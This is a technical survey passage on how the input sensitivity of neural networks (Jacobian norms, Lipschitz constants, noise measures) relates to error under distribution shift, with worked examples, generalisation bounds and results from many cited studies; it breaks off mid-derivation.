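# Sensitivity of neural networks to small input changes as a predictor of out-of-distribution failure

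## What input sensitivity is and how it is measured

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. For example, a network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class. It is sensitive at a given photograph if a faint change to the pixels changes the scores a lot. Much of the interest in input sensitivity comes from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify them. Images from ordinary cameras can cause the same kind of error without anyone altering them.

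In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) ran Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, on two images taken 0.03 seconds apart. Both images show the same four people and look alike to a human. The network finds a man but misses a woman in the first image, and does the reverse in the second. Tung and colleagues attribute flips like this to small disturbances such as camera noise and changes in light.

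The hypothesis is that such sensitivity is a sign that a network may also fail on data unlike its training data. For example, a network that stops detecting a pedestrian when the light flickers may also fail on footage from another city or season. A link is plausible because new data lies some distance from the training data, and a function that varies steeply can produce a larger error over the same distance. But sensitivity describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and a change such as nightfall may move the input far outside it. A stable output can also be wrong. Tung and colleagues point out that a detector that misses every object in both frames is perfectly consistent but has an accuracy of zero.

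### Gradients, the Jacobian and its norms

A network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and produces an output f(x), a list of K numbers. The input gradient of one output is the list of its derivatives with respect to each of the d input numbers. The parameter gradient, which is used to train the network, instead holds the derivatives of a loss with respect to the network's weights. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the K outputs, so its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input number j. A small change δ in the input changes the output by approximately Jδ.

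The Jacobian can be very large. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, worked with classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where each Jacobian is 1,000 by 150,528. That is about 150 million entries for one image, so researchers boil the matrix down to a single number, its norm. Two norms are in common use:

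- The spectral norm is the largest output change that an input step of length 1 can cause, to first order. It describes the worst direction.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It describes the average case.

The link between the Frobenius norm and the average case comes from a short calculation, which Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, set out. Add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s to every input number. Output i then changes by the sum, over all inputs j, of the entry Jij times the noise on input j. Square that sum and average it over the noise. The products that involve two different inputs average to zero, because the noise on one input is independent of the noise on the other. Each squared term averages to s times Jij². Adding up over all outputs gives

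expected squared output change ≈ s × (Frobenius norm of J)².

The result is exact for a linear function. It holds for a network as long as the noise is too small to change the derivatives much.

If a score equals 3 times one input plus 4 times another, its gradient is (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. A step of length 0.1 can therefore change the score by at most 0.5. The step (0.06, 0.08) changes it by that much, while the step (0.08, −0.06), which has the same length, does not change it. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 (variance 0.01) to each input produces a mean squared change in the score of 0.01 × 25 = 0.25.

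With a single output, the spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, but with several outputs they can differ. Suppose the weights 3 and 4 belonged to two separate outputs, each depending on its own input. The Frobenius norm would still be 5, but the spectral norm would be 4, because no input step of length 1 could get the full effect of both weights at once.

Random noise changes a network's output less than a step of the same length in the worst direction, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of 150,528 pixel values has a length of about √150,528 σ, or 388σ. For a linear score with gradient length g, that noise typically moves the score by σg, while a step of the same length in the worst direction moves it by 388σg. A network can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail under an adversarial change too faint to see.

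### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant describes the network over a whole set of points, rather than at one point as a norm of the Jacobian does. It is the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs u and v in the set, the distance between f(u) and f(v) is at most L times the distance between u and v. The global constant covers all inputs, and a local constant covers only those near a given input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the theory and explain how the constant relates to derivatives. On a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant of a single differentiable output is the largest gradient length in the set. The (3, 4) score has the same gradient everywhere, so its local and global constants are all 5.

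Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies one linear rule in each. Within a region, the local Lipschitz constant of a single output is the length of its gradient. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) builds on this fact.

Finding the largest value over all regions is much harder. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as networks grow, and researchers use bounds instead. For a simple ReLU network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound. The largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs is a lower bound. Khromov and Singh computed both. On a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound was 389, while a dense search over a million points found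 144, close to the lower bound. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Vision transformers have no finite upper bound, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another.

An upper bound that large is true but uninformative. The sampled lower bound appears to track how the network behaves near its data, but it cannot guarantee anything about inputs outside the sample, where the network could be more sensitive. Local constants partly solve this problem. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) explains that a global constant has to hold even for pairs of inputs that are far apart, which can make it much looser than a local one.

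### Measures that need no derivatives

Another way to measure sensitivity is to perturb the input and record how the outputs change. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, add Gaussian noise to an input, average the resulting changes over the outputs, and compute the variance of that average over many inputs and noise draws. In their timings, this took about 0.09 seconds, compared with about 1.17 for the Jacobian. The variance is not quite the same quantity as the squared Frobenius norm. If one output rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the changes cancel in the average, whereas the Frobenius norm counts both.

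Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a black box. They look for the smallest θ such that the network's mean squared error under noise is at most θ with a chosen probability, 95% in their experiments. This value reflects both sensitivity and inaccuracy, since a network that is wrong on clean data has a high error even without noise. They therefore also compare the network's outputs on noisy and clean inputs, which measures sensitivity alone and doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

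For a classifier, the label flip rate is often the more practical measure. It is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the image is altered mildly, such as by shifting it slightly or making it a little brighter. It can also be computed without correct labels. What it measures depends entirely on which alterations the tester chooses, and it doesn't capture changes in the scores that leave the predicted class the same.

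The smallest adversarial perturbation is the length of the shortest change to an input that alters the predicted class, so a larger value means lower sensitivity. It depends on both the slope of the score and the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. For example, suppose the sign of the score with gradient (3, 4) decides between two classes. The gradient has length 5 at every input, so an input with a score of 1 is 1/5 = 0.2 away from a different decision, and an input with a score of 10 is 10/5 = 2 away. An attack program that finds a successful change gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and a proof is needed to show that no shorter change exists.

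### Units, logits and probabilities

All of these numbers depend on the units of the inputs. If the first input of the (3, 4) score is a length in metres, switching to centimetres reduces its weight from 3 to 0.03 and the length of the gradient from 5 to almost exactly 4, even though the function is the same. Likewise, a network that takes pixel values from 0 to 255 has gradients 255 times smaller than the same network with pixel values from 0 to 1. Levene and Harris deal with this by scaling the noise on each numerical feature to that feature's spread in the data.

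The other choice is which output to differentiate. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2, not 1 as earlier work stated, so the probabilities change by at most half as much as the logits. The change can be far smaller where the network is very confident, because softmax is almost flat there.

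Published results disagree about whether sensitivity is better measured on the logits or on the probabilities after softmax. Novak and colleagues, who found that sensitivity correlates with error on new data from the same source, differentiated the probabilities and reported that logits predicted test performance less well. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite. The Jacobian norm's correlation with test loss was 0.414 before softmax and 0.116 after it, while the correlation for their own noise measure was 0.648 before and 0.381 after. Novak and colleagues studied fully connected networks that fitted their training data perfectly, whereas this comparison used convolutional networks (VGG and ResNet), which may account for some of the disagreement. A claim that one network is "more sensitive" than another is therefore incomplete without specifying whether sensitivity was measured before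 or after softmax.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Shifts vary considerably in how closely they relate to sensitivity.

Corruptions, usually noise, blur, haze or low light, degrade an image without changing its content. They are the closest match to the small changes that sensitivity measures describe, but they vary in size. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small test photographs by increasing factors, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.804, then 0.552, then 0.379. A derivative taken at the original photograph is most relevant to the first part of that decline.

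Changes of place or population bring in different scenes, people or equipment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions images from different hospitals and lane markings in different cities. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that has to detect people in winter clothes. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), all eight pedestrian detectors tested missed people of different age groups at significantly different rates at one level of image contrast, and seven of the eight did so at the highest level. A change in the mix of pedestrians would then change the overall error rate even if image quality stayed the same. Changes of this kind are less directly linked to sensitivity, because a small adjustment of pixels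 can't turn one street into another.

New object classes are things the network has no label for. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training set had no class for dogs. Any label the system gives the dog is wrong, however smooth the network is. Terminology varies in the literature. Li and colleagues use "semantic shift" for new classes, while Ferreira and colleagues use it for familiar classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as winter clothes.

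Finally, some shifts change the correct answer. Levene and Harris leave categorical features such as gender out of their noise tests because altering one would change what the record means. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a photograph of a dog still counts as one after it has been brightened until almost nothing is visible. When the correct answer changes, the output should change too, so an insensitive network makes an error because its output stays the same.

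### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

People often use one name for both out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input is unlike the training data, and failure prediction, which means deciding whether the network's output on that input is wrong. The brightened photographs show that the two tasks can have different answers for the same image. At the second brightness level the images are visibly odd, yet the classifier still gets 80% of them right, and it gets 6% of the untouched images wrong.

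Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known answers to reject every unusual input and accept every ordinary one. Even when all the unusual inputs came from new classes, which suits such a detector best, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median experiment because those errors were on ordinary inputs. It missed more on corrupted and adversarial images.

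Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard out-of-distribution (OOD) score, based on how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features, separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives falsely flagged as the alarm threshold moves. For example, two wrong outputs and three right ones form six wrong-right pairs, and a warning score that ranks the wrong output higher in five of them has an AUROC of 0.83. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases counted as positive. A high value for spotting unusual inputs is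 not evidence that the same score spots errors.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add a third boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An image can fall outside the specified conditions, fall within them but be unlike the training images, or fall within them and resemble the training images but still cause the network to fail. They draw all three boundaries as regions in the space of possible inputs. A photograph with 150,528 pixel values is a single point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A region of that space is a set of photographs, such as every version of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a fixed amount. A patch is a group of neighbouring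 pixels inside one photograph.

### Object detectors

Many safety applications need an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Its raw output contains many more boxes than there are objects, so a confidence threshold first removes boxes with low scores. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the higher-scoring box where two boxes of the same class overlap heavily.

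Intersection over union measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 square pixels and cover 120 in total, which gives 0.67. A box usually counts as a correct detection if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

These steps matter for sensitivity because they turn gradual changes into sudden ones. With the threshold of 0.7 that Tung and colleagues used, a fall in confidence from 0.71 to 0.69 removes a person from the output, while a larger fall from 0.99 to 0.75 does not. Confidence can also fall much further. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car through the front camera of a Tesla and fed the video to several detectors. One detector's confidence in the car was 0.98 with the car's emergency lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

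Lowering the threshold would recover lost objects but also raise more false alarms. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting image manipulations in context*, applied moderate blur and haze to images of people and calculated how many false alarms per image one would have to accept to detect each person. For one detector, the number rose by three to five orders of magnitude in the worst examples. Operators cannot retune the threshold for each frame, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, fixed it on clean images before testing drone-based search for missing people. In severe low light, their three detectors found no one. They note that a frame with no detections looks the same to the operator whether the ground is empty or the network has missed everyone on it.

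Small input changes can cause errors in an object detector's box positions as well as its confidence scores. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) reports that detectors lost 12 to 15 points of mean average precision on naturally perturbed video frames. This metric summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. The loss was no smaller when detections were scored on their boxes alone, regardless of class. A definition of sensitivity for detectors therefore has to specify whether it covers changes in the scores, the boxes or the final list of objects.

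### Three uses of a sensitivity measure

Sensitivity measures can be used to rank models or to flag single inputs. To rank models, a tester averages a measure over many inputs for each candidate network and expects the less sensitive networks to make fewer errors on new data. To flag inputs, a runtime monitor, which watches a network in use, can check the measure for each input and raise an alarm when the value is high.

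Sensitivity can correctly rank networks by how many mistakes they make without helping to predict which inputs a given network will get wrong. Suppose network A is more sensitive than network B on every image and also makes more mistakes, so sensitivity ranks the two correctly. If A's mistakes are spread evenly across the images where it is more and less sensitive, its sensitivity on an image doesn't help predict whether it will get that image wrong.

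Sensitivity can also be used to guarantee behaviour in a region of input space. This requires an upper bound that holds for every input in the region, including untested ones, rather than an average or a value at one point. If the bound is small enough compared with the margin, it proves that the predicted class cannot change anywhere in the region. This is a much stronger result than a low average sensitivity, but it applies only to that region. It also doesn't show that the predicted class is correct, so anyone who uses it in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) has to establish that separately.

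## What theory proves about sensitivity and error on new data

A network that fits its training examples should also do well on a new input close to one of them if its loss changes little between the two. Loss measures how wrong an output is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Several theorems use this idea to bound error, but the bounds are often so large that they exclude no possible error rate, and their assumptions become harder to check as the new data move away from the training data.

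### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, consider new data from the same source as the training data. Before seeing the training set, they divide the space of possible examples, each an input with its correct label, into K cells. They call a learning algorithm robust if the trained model's loss on each training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same cell.

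Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one source, and the loss lies between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

ε accounts for the change in loss between a training example and other points in its cell. The square root accounts for sampling error, since a cell may hold a larger or smaller share of the training examples than of the data in general. With 10,000 cells, a loss of at most 1, δ = 0.01 and the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, the square root is about 0.10.

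Sensitivity affects ε. If the loss has Lipschitz constant c and no cell is wider than γ, then ε is at most cγ. When the loss is steep, keeping ε small therefore requires small cells, which make K large. For a network with d layers, Xu and Mannor bound the Lipschitz constant by roughly (αβ)^d, where α limits the sum of the absolute weights going into any unit and β limits the slope of the activation function. This bound depends on the number of layers but not on the number of units in each. With α = 3, β = 1 and ten layers, it is about 59,000.

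Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker kind of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for a model to generalise. This weaker property only requires the average loss on most fresh samples to end up close to the training loss, which is nearly a restatement of generalisation. It puts no limit on the Jacobian, so the theorem does not imply that sensitive networks must fail on new data. Than, Phan and Vu (2024) point out in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in the original sense.

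### From the Jacobian to a generalisation bound

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, connect this framework to the Jacobian. Take a training example that the network classifies correctly, and let m be its margin. An input step has to bring the margin down to zero before the predicted class can change. If the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most S along the way, a step of length r moves the whole list of outputs by at most Sr. The difference between two outputs can change by at most √2 times that. Hence

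distance to the nearest change of class ≥ m / (√2 S).

With a margin of 10 and S = 5, no step shorter than 1.41 can change the class. Sokolić and colleagues multiply by √2 where this derivation divides by it, so their distance is twice as long, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on the constant. Robustness certificates use the same inequality with a proven value of S.

If every training example is more than γ away from a change in the predicted class, we can choose cells at most γ wide, each containing examples with only one correct label. A training example and any other example in its cell then have the same label and get the same prediction, so their 0-1 losses are equal. This makes ε zero and leaves only the number of cells to count.

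That number depends on the shape of the data. Sokolić and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. Covering the surface then takes at most (2C/γ)^k cells per class, where C describes its size and curvature. Leaving out a small term for δ, the result is

generalisation gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 × number of classes × (2C/γ)^k / n).

If training halves the Jacobian norm near the training examples and leaves the margins unchanged, the guaranteed distance γ doubles and the number of cells falls by a factor of 2^k. The bound is therefore smaller when the Jacobian norm is small relative to the margins, whatever the network's depth or width.

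### Why these bounds rarely give useful numbers

The exponent k is the main difficulty. With ten classes and C equal to twice γ, there are 10 × 4^k cells. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 139 training examples per cell, or about 1.4 million examples in total if k is 5, 1.5 billion if k is 10, and 1.5 × 10^15 if k is 20.

Sokolić and colleagues also found that versions of their bound built from products of weight norms wrongly predicted that deeper and wider networks would do worse on new data. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, using a method that fixes the length of each row of weights. Almost all of these networks fitted the training set perfectly, and the deeper and wider ones did better on test images.

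In the same experiment, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training images fell as the networks got deeper and wider, consistent with their better test results. But at the test images, the largest norm rose with depth. Sokolić and colleagues argue that the norm should be measured at the training images, because their theorem only concerns the neighbourhood of those images. However, the theorem depends on the largest norm anywhere in that neighbourhood, which measurements at the images alone can miss.

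Than and colleagues measured this looseness on 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They divided the images into 10,000 cells and computed several bounds on each network's error rate. One bound, from *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), refines Xu and Mannor's theorem by reducing the term for sampling luck, but it keeps ε. It gave values from 1.34 to 1.53, which are uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

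This is because ε is a worst case over all cells. With the 0-1 loss, a single cell containing both a correctly classified training image and a misclassified image makes ε equal to 1. Than and colleagues prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier if the classes overlap, and more data doesn't help.

They then replaced the worst case in each cell with an average. This lowered the bounds to between 0.55 and 0.92, for networks whose actual error rates were between 16% and 30%. The bounds also ranked the networks almost perfectly by accuracy, with a correlation of −0.979. However, the published figures suggest that this correlation is not good evidence for sensitivity as a predictor.

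For ResNet-18, the training error was 0.212 and the average error in the cells around the training images was 0.310. If the network's correctness on a training image were independent of its correctness on another image in the same cell, its losses on the two images would differ with probability 0.212 × 0.690 + 0.788 × 0.310 = 0.391. The reported sensitivity term was 0.390, and the same calculation reproduces the term for the other networks checked (VGG13, ResNet-152 and a Swin transformer). The cells were evidently too coarse to measure local sensitivity, so the term reflected only the two error rates.

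Computing the bound also required 50,000 labelled images that the networks had not trained on. Counting a network's mistakes on those images gives its error rate without the bound, to within about 0.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

Than and colleagues also describe a bound by Hou and others that uses local Lipschitz constants directly. It still contains the global constant and a term for the number of cells, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For data from the same source as the training data, theory gives reason to expect a link between sensitivity and error, but a held-out test set gives a much better estimate of that error.

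### Shifted data and the Wasserstein distance

A held-out test set is less useful when the data change. Sokolić and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 images of hand gestures by six people. It classified about 97% of new images of the same people correctly, but only 45% to 47% of images of four other people, depending on the training method. Xu and Mannor conjectured that their theorem could be extended to such cases by adding a term for the difference between the training and test distributions.

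A simple bound of this kind uses the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, with more sand where inputs are more common, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. For two equally large sets of photographs, old and new, it is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching each old photograph with a different new one.

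Let g(x) be the expected loss at input x, averaged over the labels that could be correct there. Assume that an input has the same label probabilities in the old and new data, so that only the mix of inputs changes. Researchers call this covariate shift. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the bound takes three steps:

1. Pair each old input x with a new input x′. The change in expected loss is the average of g(x′) − g(x) over the pairs.
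2. Each of these differences is at most L times the distance between x and x′, so the average is at most L times the average distance.
3. This holds for every way of pairing the inputs, including the one with the smallest average distance.

Therefore

change in expected loss ≤ L × Wasserstein distance.

This bound needs a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, which the 0-1 loss usually lacks because it jumps wherever the predicted class changes. A smoother choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When the prediction is wrong, this probability is at most one half, so the error rate is at most twice the expected loss.

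Suppose L is 0.05 and the Wasserstein distance is 2. The expected loss can then rise by at most 0.10. If it started at 0.05, it ends at no more than 0.15, and the error rate is at most 30%. With L = 5, the bound allows a rise of 10, which is too large to limit the error rate because neither the loss nor the error rate can exceed 1.

Large distances between images weaken the bound further. Brightening every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves a photograph with 150,528 values a distance of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If all the photographs shift like this, L must be below about 0.0026 to keep the rise in loss that the bound permits under 0.10. The bound must cover the case where brightening is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, even if the network barely reacts to it.

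### What the network's Jacobian leaves out

The constant L belongs to the expected loss, which depends on the world as well as the network. If p(y|x) is the probability that label y is correct for input x, then g(x) is the sum over labels of p(y|x) times the loss for that label. Differentiating the product gives

gradient of g = Σ p(y|x) × (gradient of the loss for y) + Σ (loss for y) × (gradient of p(y|x)).

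The chain rule gives the first sum in terms of the network's Jacobian. The second sum measures how quickly the correct label changes as the input changes, and the Jacobian contains no information about that.

For example, let x be a road-wetness reading between 0 and 1, and suppose the chance that a certain speed is safe is 1 − x. A network that always gives "safe" a probability of 1 has a Jacobian of zero everywhere, so no network is less sensitive to its input. Its expected loss is x, so L is 1. If the roads go from completely dry to completely wet, the Wasserstein distance is 1 and the network goes from always right to always wrong. Its expected loss rises from 0 to 1, the most the bound allows.

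### Data that move over time

The Wasserstein bound treats every direction of input change as the worst one. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, accounts for the direction in which the data move. Landers studies a network that stays fixed after training while its inputs drift, as when a sensor ages.

Let X be the input at time t and V its velocity, the rate at which each input number is changing. To first order, the network's output changes at the rate JV, the Jacobian times the velocity. The risk r(t) is the expected loss at time t. Landers bounds the variance of the risk over a period of length T, in other words how far it strays from its own average. The proof has four steps:

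1. A quantity can only stray from its average if it changes. A classical inequality makes this exact: the variance of r over the period is at most T/π² times the integral of the squared rate of change of r.
2. The rate of change of r is the average, over inputs, of the gradient of g times V.
3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares.
4. Landers assumes that, along the path the data take, the gradient of g times V is never larger in size than β times the length of JV. This is the domination assumption.

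Together they give

variance of risk over time ≤ (β²T/π²) × ∫ E‖JV‖² dt,

where E is the average over inputs and the integral runs from 0 to T.

If a score has gradient (3, 4) and the data move in the direction of the gradient at a speed of 0.04, then JV is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and its square is 0.04. With T = 1 and β = 1, the variance of the risk is at most 0.04/π² ≈ 0.0041, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.064. If the data move at the same speed in the direction (4, −3), JV is zero and the risk can't change. Under the assumption, the risk varies over time only if the data move in directions that change the model's score.

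If the drift continues at the same rate, the limit on the standard deviation grows in proportion to T, so it would be 0.64 over a period ten times as long.

A steady risk can still be high, but measuring it at the start gives an upper limit on its later value, because the same assumptions limit how far it can rise. In the example, the risk changes at a rate of at most 0.2, so by the end of the period it can be at most 0.2 above its starting value.

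This result relies heavily on the domination assumption, which holds if the loss depends on the input only through the network's output. Landers shows that β = 1 is enough for a two-class network with a fixed target probability and cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. The assumption fails for the road-wetness network because JV is zero but the expected loss rises, so no value of β is large enough.

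Landers therefore proves a second version with a remainder q, which covers the change in expected loss that comes from the labels. The bound becomes

variance of risk over time ≤ (T/π²) × ∫ E(β‖JV‖ + q)² dt.

If q is 0.3 throughout the earlier example, the limit on the standard deviation rises from 0.064 to 0.5/π, or about 0.16. Making the network flatter reduces only the part of this limit that contains the Jacobian. Estimating q requires knowing how the correct labels vary, which takes labelled data or knowledge of the subject.

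An experiment by Landers shows how much the remainder can matter. A single input drifts from 0 to 2, and a setting c controls how quickly the probability of each label changes with it. Landers trained simple classifiers to be nearly flat in the direction of the drift. When c was zero, this cut the variance of the risk from 0.0092 to 0.00000006. When c was 2, the classifiers were still nearly flat, but the variance was 0.0055. In all 400 runs with c above zero, the bound failed without the remainder and held with it.

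Even when it holds, the bound can be very loose. In another synthetic test, ordinary training gave an average variance of 0.00325 and an average squared steepness of 41.5 in the drift direction. The data's speed never fell below 0.55. If that steepness is typical of the whole path, and T and β are both 1, the bound exceeds 1, hundreds of times the measured variance.

The theorem may be more useful as a guide to what to measure. It implies that neither the speed of the drift nor the steepness of the network is enough alone. Landers tested this on a network that estimates carbon monoxide levels from sensors in an Italian city. The test used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Squared drift speed had a correlation of 0.17 with the squared change in risk over the next two weeks. Multiplying squared drift speed by steepness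 lowered the correlation to 0.04, but averaging the product over two or three periods raised it to 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. On electricity-demand data, the same averages gave 0.31 and 0.34, but those data covered only six monthly periods. The correlations are modest, and the Italian result depends on the averaging.

The theorem also suggests training a network to be flat only in the directions of expected drift, which Landers tried on gas sensors.

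### Far from the training data

All of these bounds depend on how much the loss changes between familiar inputs and new ones. Far from the training data, the gradient at an input can be small for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so multiplying almost any input by a growing factor eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. The logit with the highest rate therefore exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1. This requires only that no two classes have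 identical coefficients in that region.

As a result, the gradients of the logits stay constant, while those of the probabilities shrink towards zero. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 2 for each unit of distance. Where the gap is zero, the top class's probability changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Where the gap is 10, that probability is 0.99995 and changes at a rate of about 0.00009. A monitor that measures the gradients of the probabilities would rate this input as very safe, and one that measures the gradients of the logits would give the same reading as the input moved further out.

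The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. They also prove that a different kind of network, based on distances to the training points, assigns nearly equal probability to every class when the input is far from those points. Its probabilities also barely change with the input there, so a small probability gradient doesn't distinguish a confident network from an unsure one.

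Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that many trained networks become less sure of their answers on unusual data. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with three training losses. They measured how unusual the new data were by training a small model to tell them apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs came to a constant. The constant was roughly the best single answer the network could give without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training set.

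In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training aligns each layer's weights with the features that familiar inputs produce in the layer before. The features of unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the network's fixed bias terms come to dominate the output. This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' result, because multiplying an input by a huge factor makes its features grow, whereas rotating a digit or turning a photograph into a sketch tends to make them shrink. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

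If a network's outputs settle near a constant across a region, its average slope there must be small, though it can still be steep over short distances. Low sensitivity then accompanies high error. With ten equally common classes, for example, a network that predicts the same class for every input is wrong 90% of the time.

Other networks become more sensitive away from their training data. Novak and colleagues followed closed loops through the space of digit images, some passing through training images and others through random points. The Jacobian norm was much lower near the training images than elsewhere. Their networks had no bias terms, so the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe may not apply to them. A gradient can therefore grow or shrink as inputs become less like the training data, depending on the network and the kind of shift, and a small gradient on its own doesn't show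 that an input is close to that data.

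## Comparisons across many trained networks

Theoretical bounds are too loose to show how strongly sensitivity and error correlate in practice, so researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different sizes and settings, measure the sensitivity of each one, and check whether the less sensitive networks have lower error. The correlation is often high when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Under distribution shift, it ranges from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the shift.

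### The Jacobian norm in fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. They varied the depth, width, activation function, starting weights, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over the test images, which requires no labels.

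Novak and colleagues' main comparison includes only networks that fitted the training data perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 2,160 networks did so. The restriction matters because a network that has learned nothing can give the same output for every input and have a Jacobian of zero. The restriction also makes the generalisation gap equal to the test error, since the training error is zero. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had a smaller gap on all four image datasets. They show this in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the link is hard to compare with later results.

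They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. The gap was smaller when the networks were trained on correct labels instead of random ones, had shifted copies added to their training images, used ReLU units instead of units that level off, or updated their weights on small batches instead of the whole training set. In each case, the Jacobian norm tended to fall along with the gap.

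Novak and colleagues tested a second measure, based on the linear regions of a ReLU network. They slid each test image sideways in small steps and counted how often a unit switched on or off. Each switch marks a crossing into a new region, so a high count means the network's slope changes often. The count rose and fell with the gap in most of the paired comparisons, but not across the full set of networks. There it mostly reflected network size, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

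Where one measures sensitivity also matters. The Jacobian norm in these networks was much lower near training images than elsewhere. On paths between training images, it was lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Along paths through random points, it stayed roughly constant. An average over random inputs, or a global Lipschitz constant, would therefore describe regions that real images never reach. Novak and colleagues also warn against extending their result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may rightly change the answer.

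### Noise sensitivity and test loss

Forouzesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithm of their noise measure and the logarithm of test loss. They used convolutional networks of several standard designs, trained on part of CIFAR-10. Each data point was an average over ten training runs of one network size, which removes much of the variation between individual networks.

They explain the relationship with an approximate derivation:

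1. For a confident classifier, the cross-entropy loss is roughly the square root of half the mean squared error of its probabilities.
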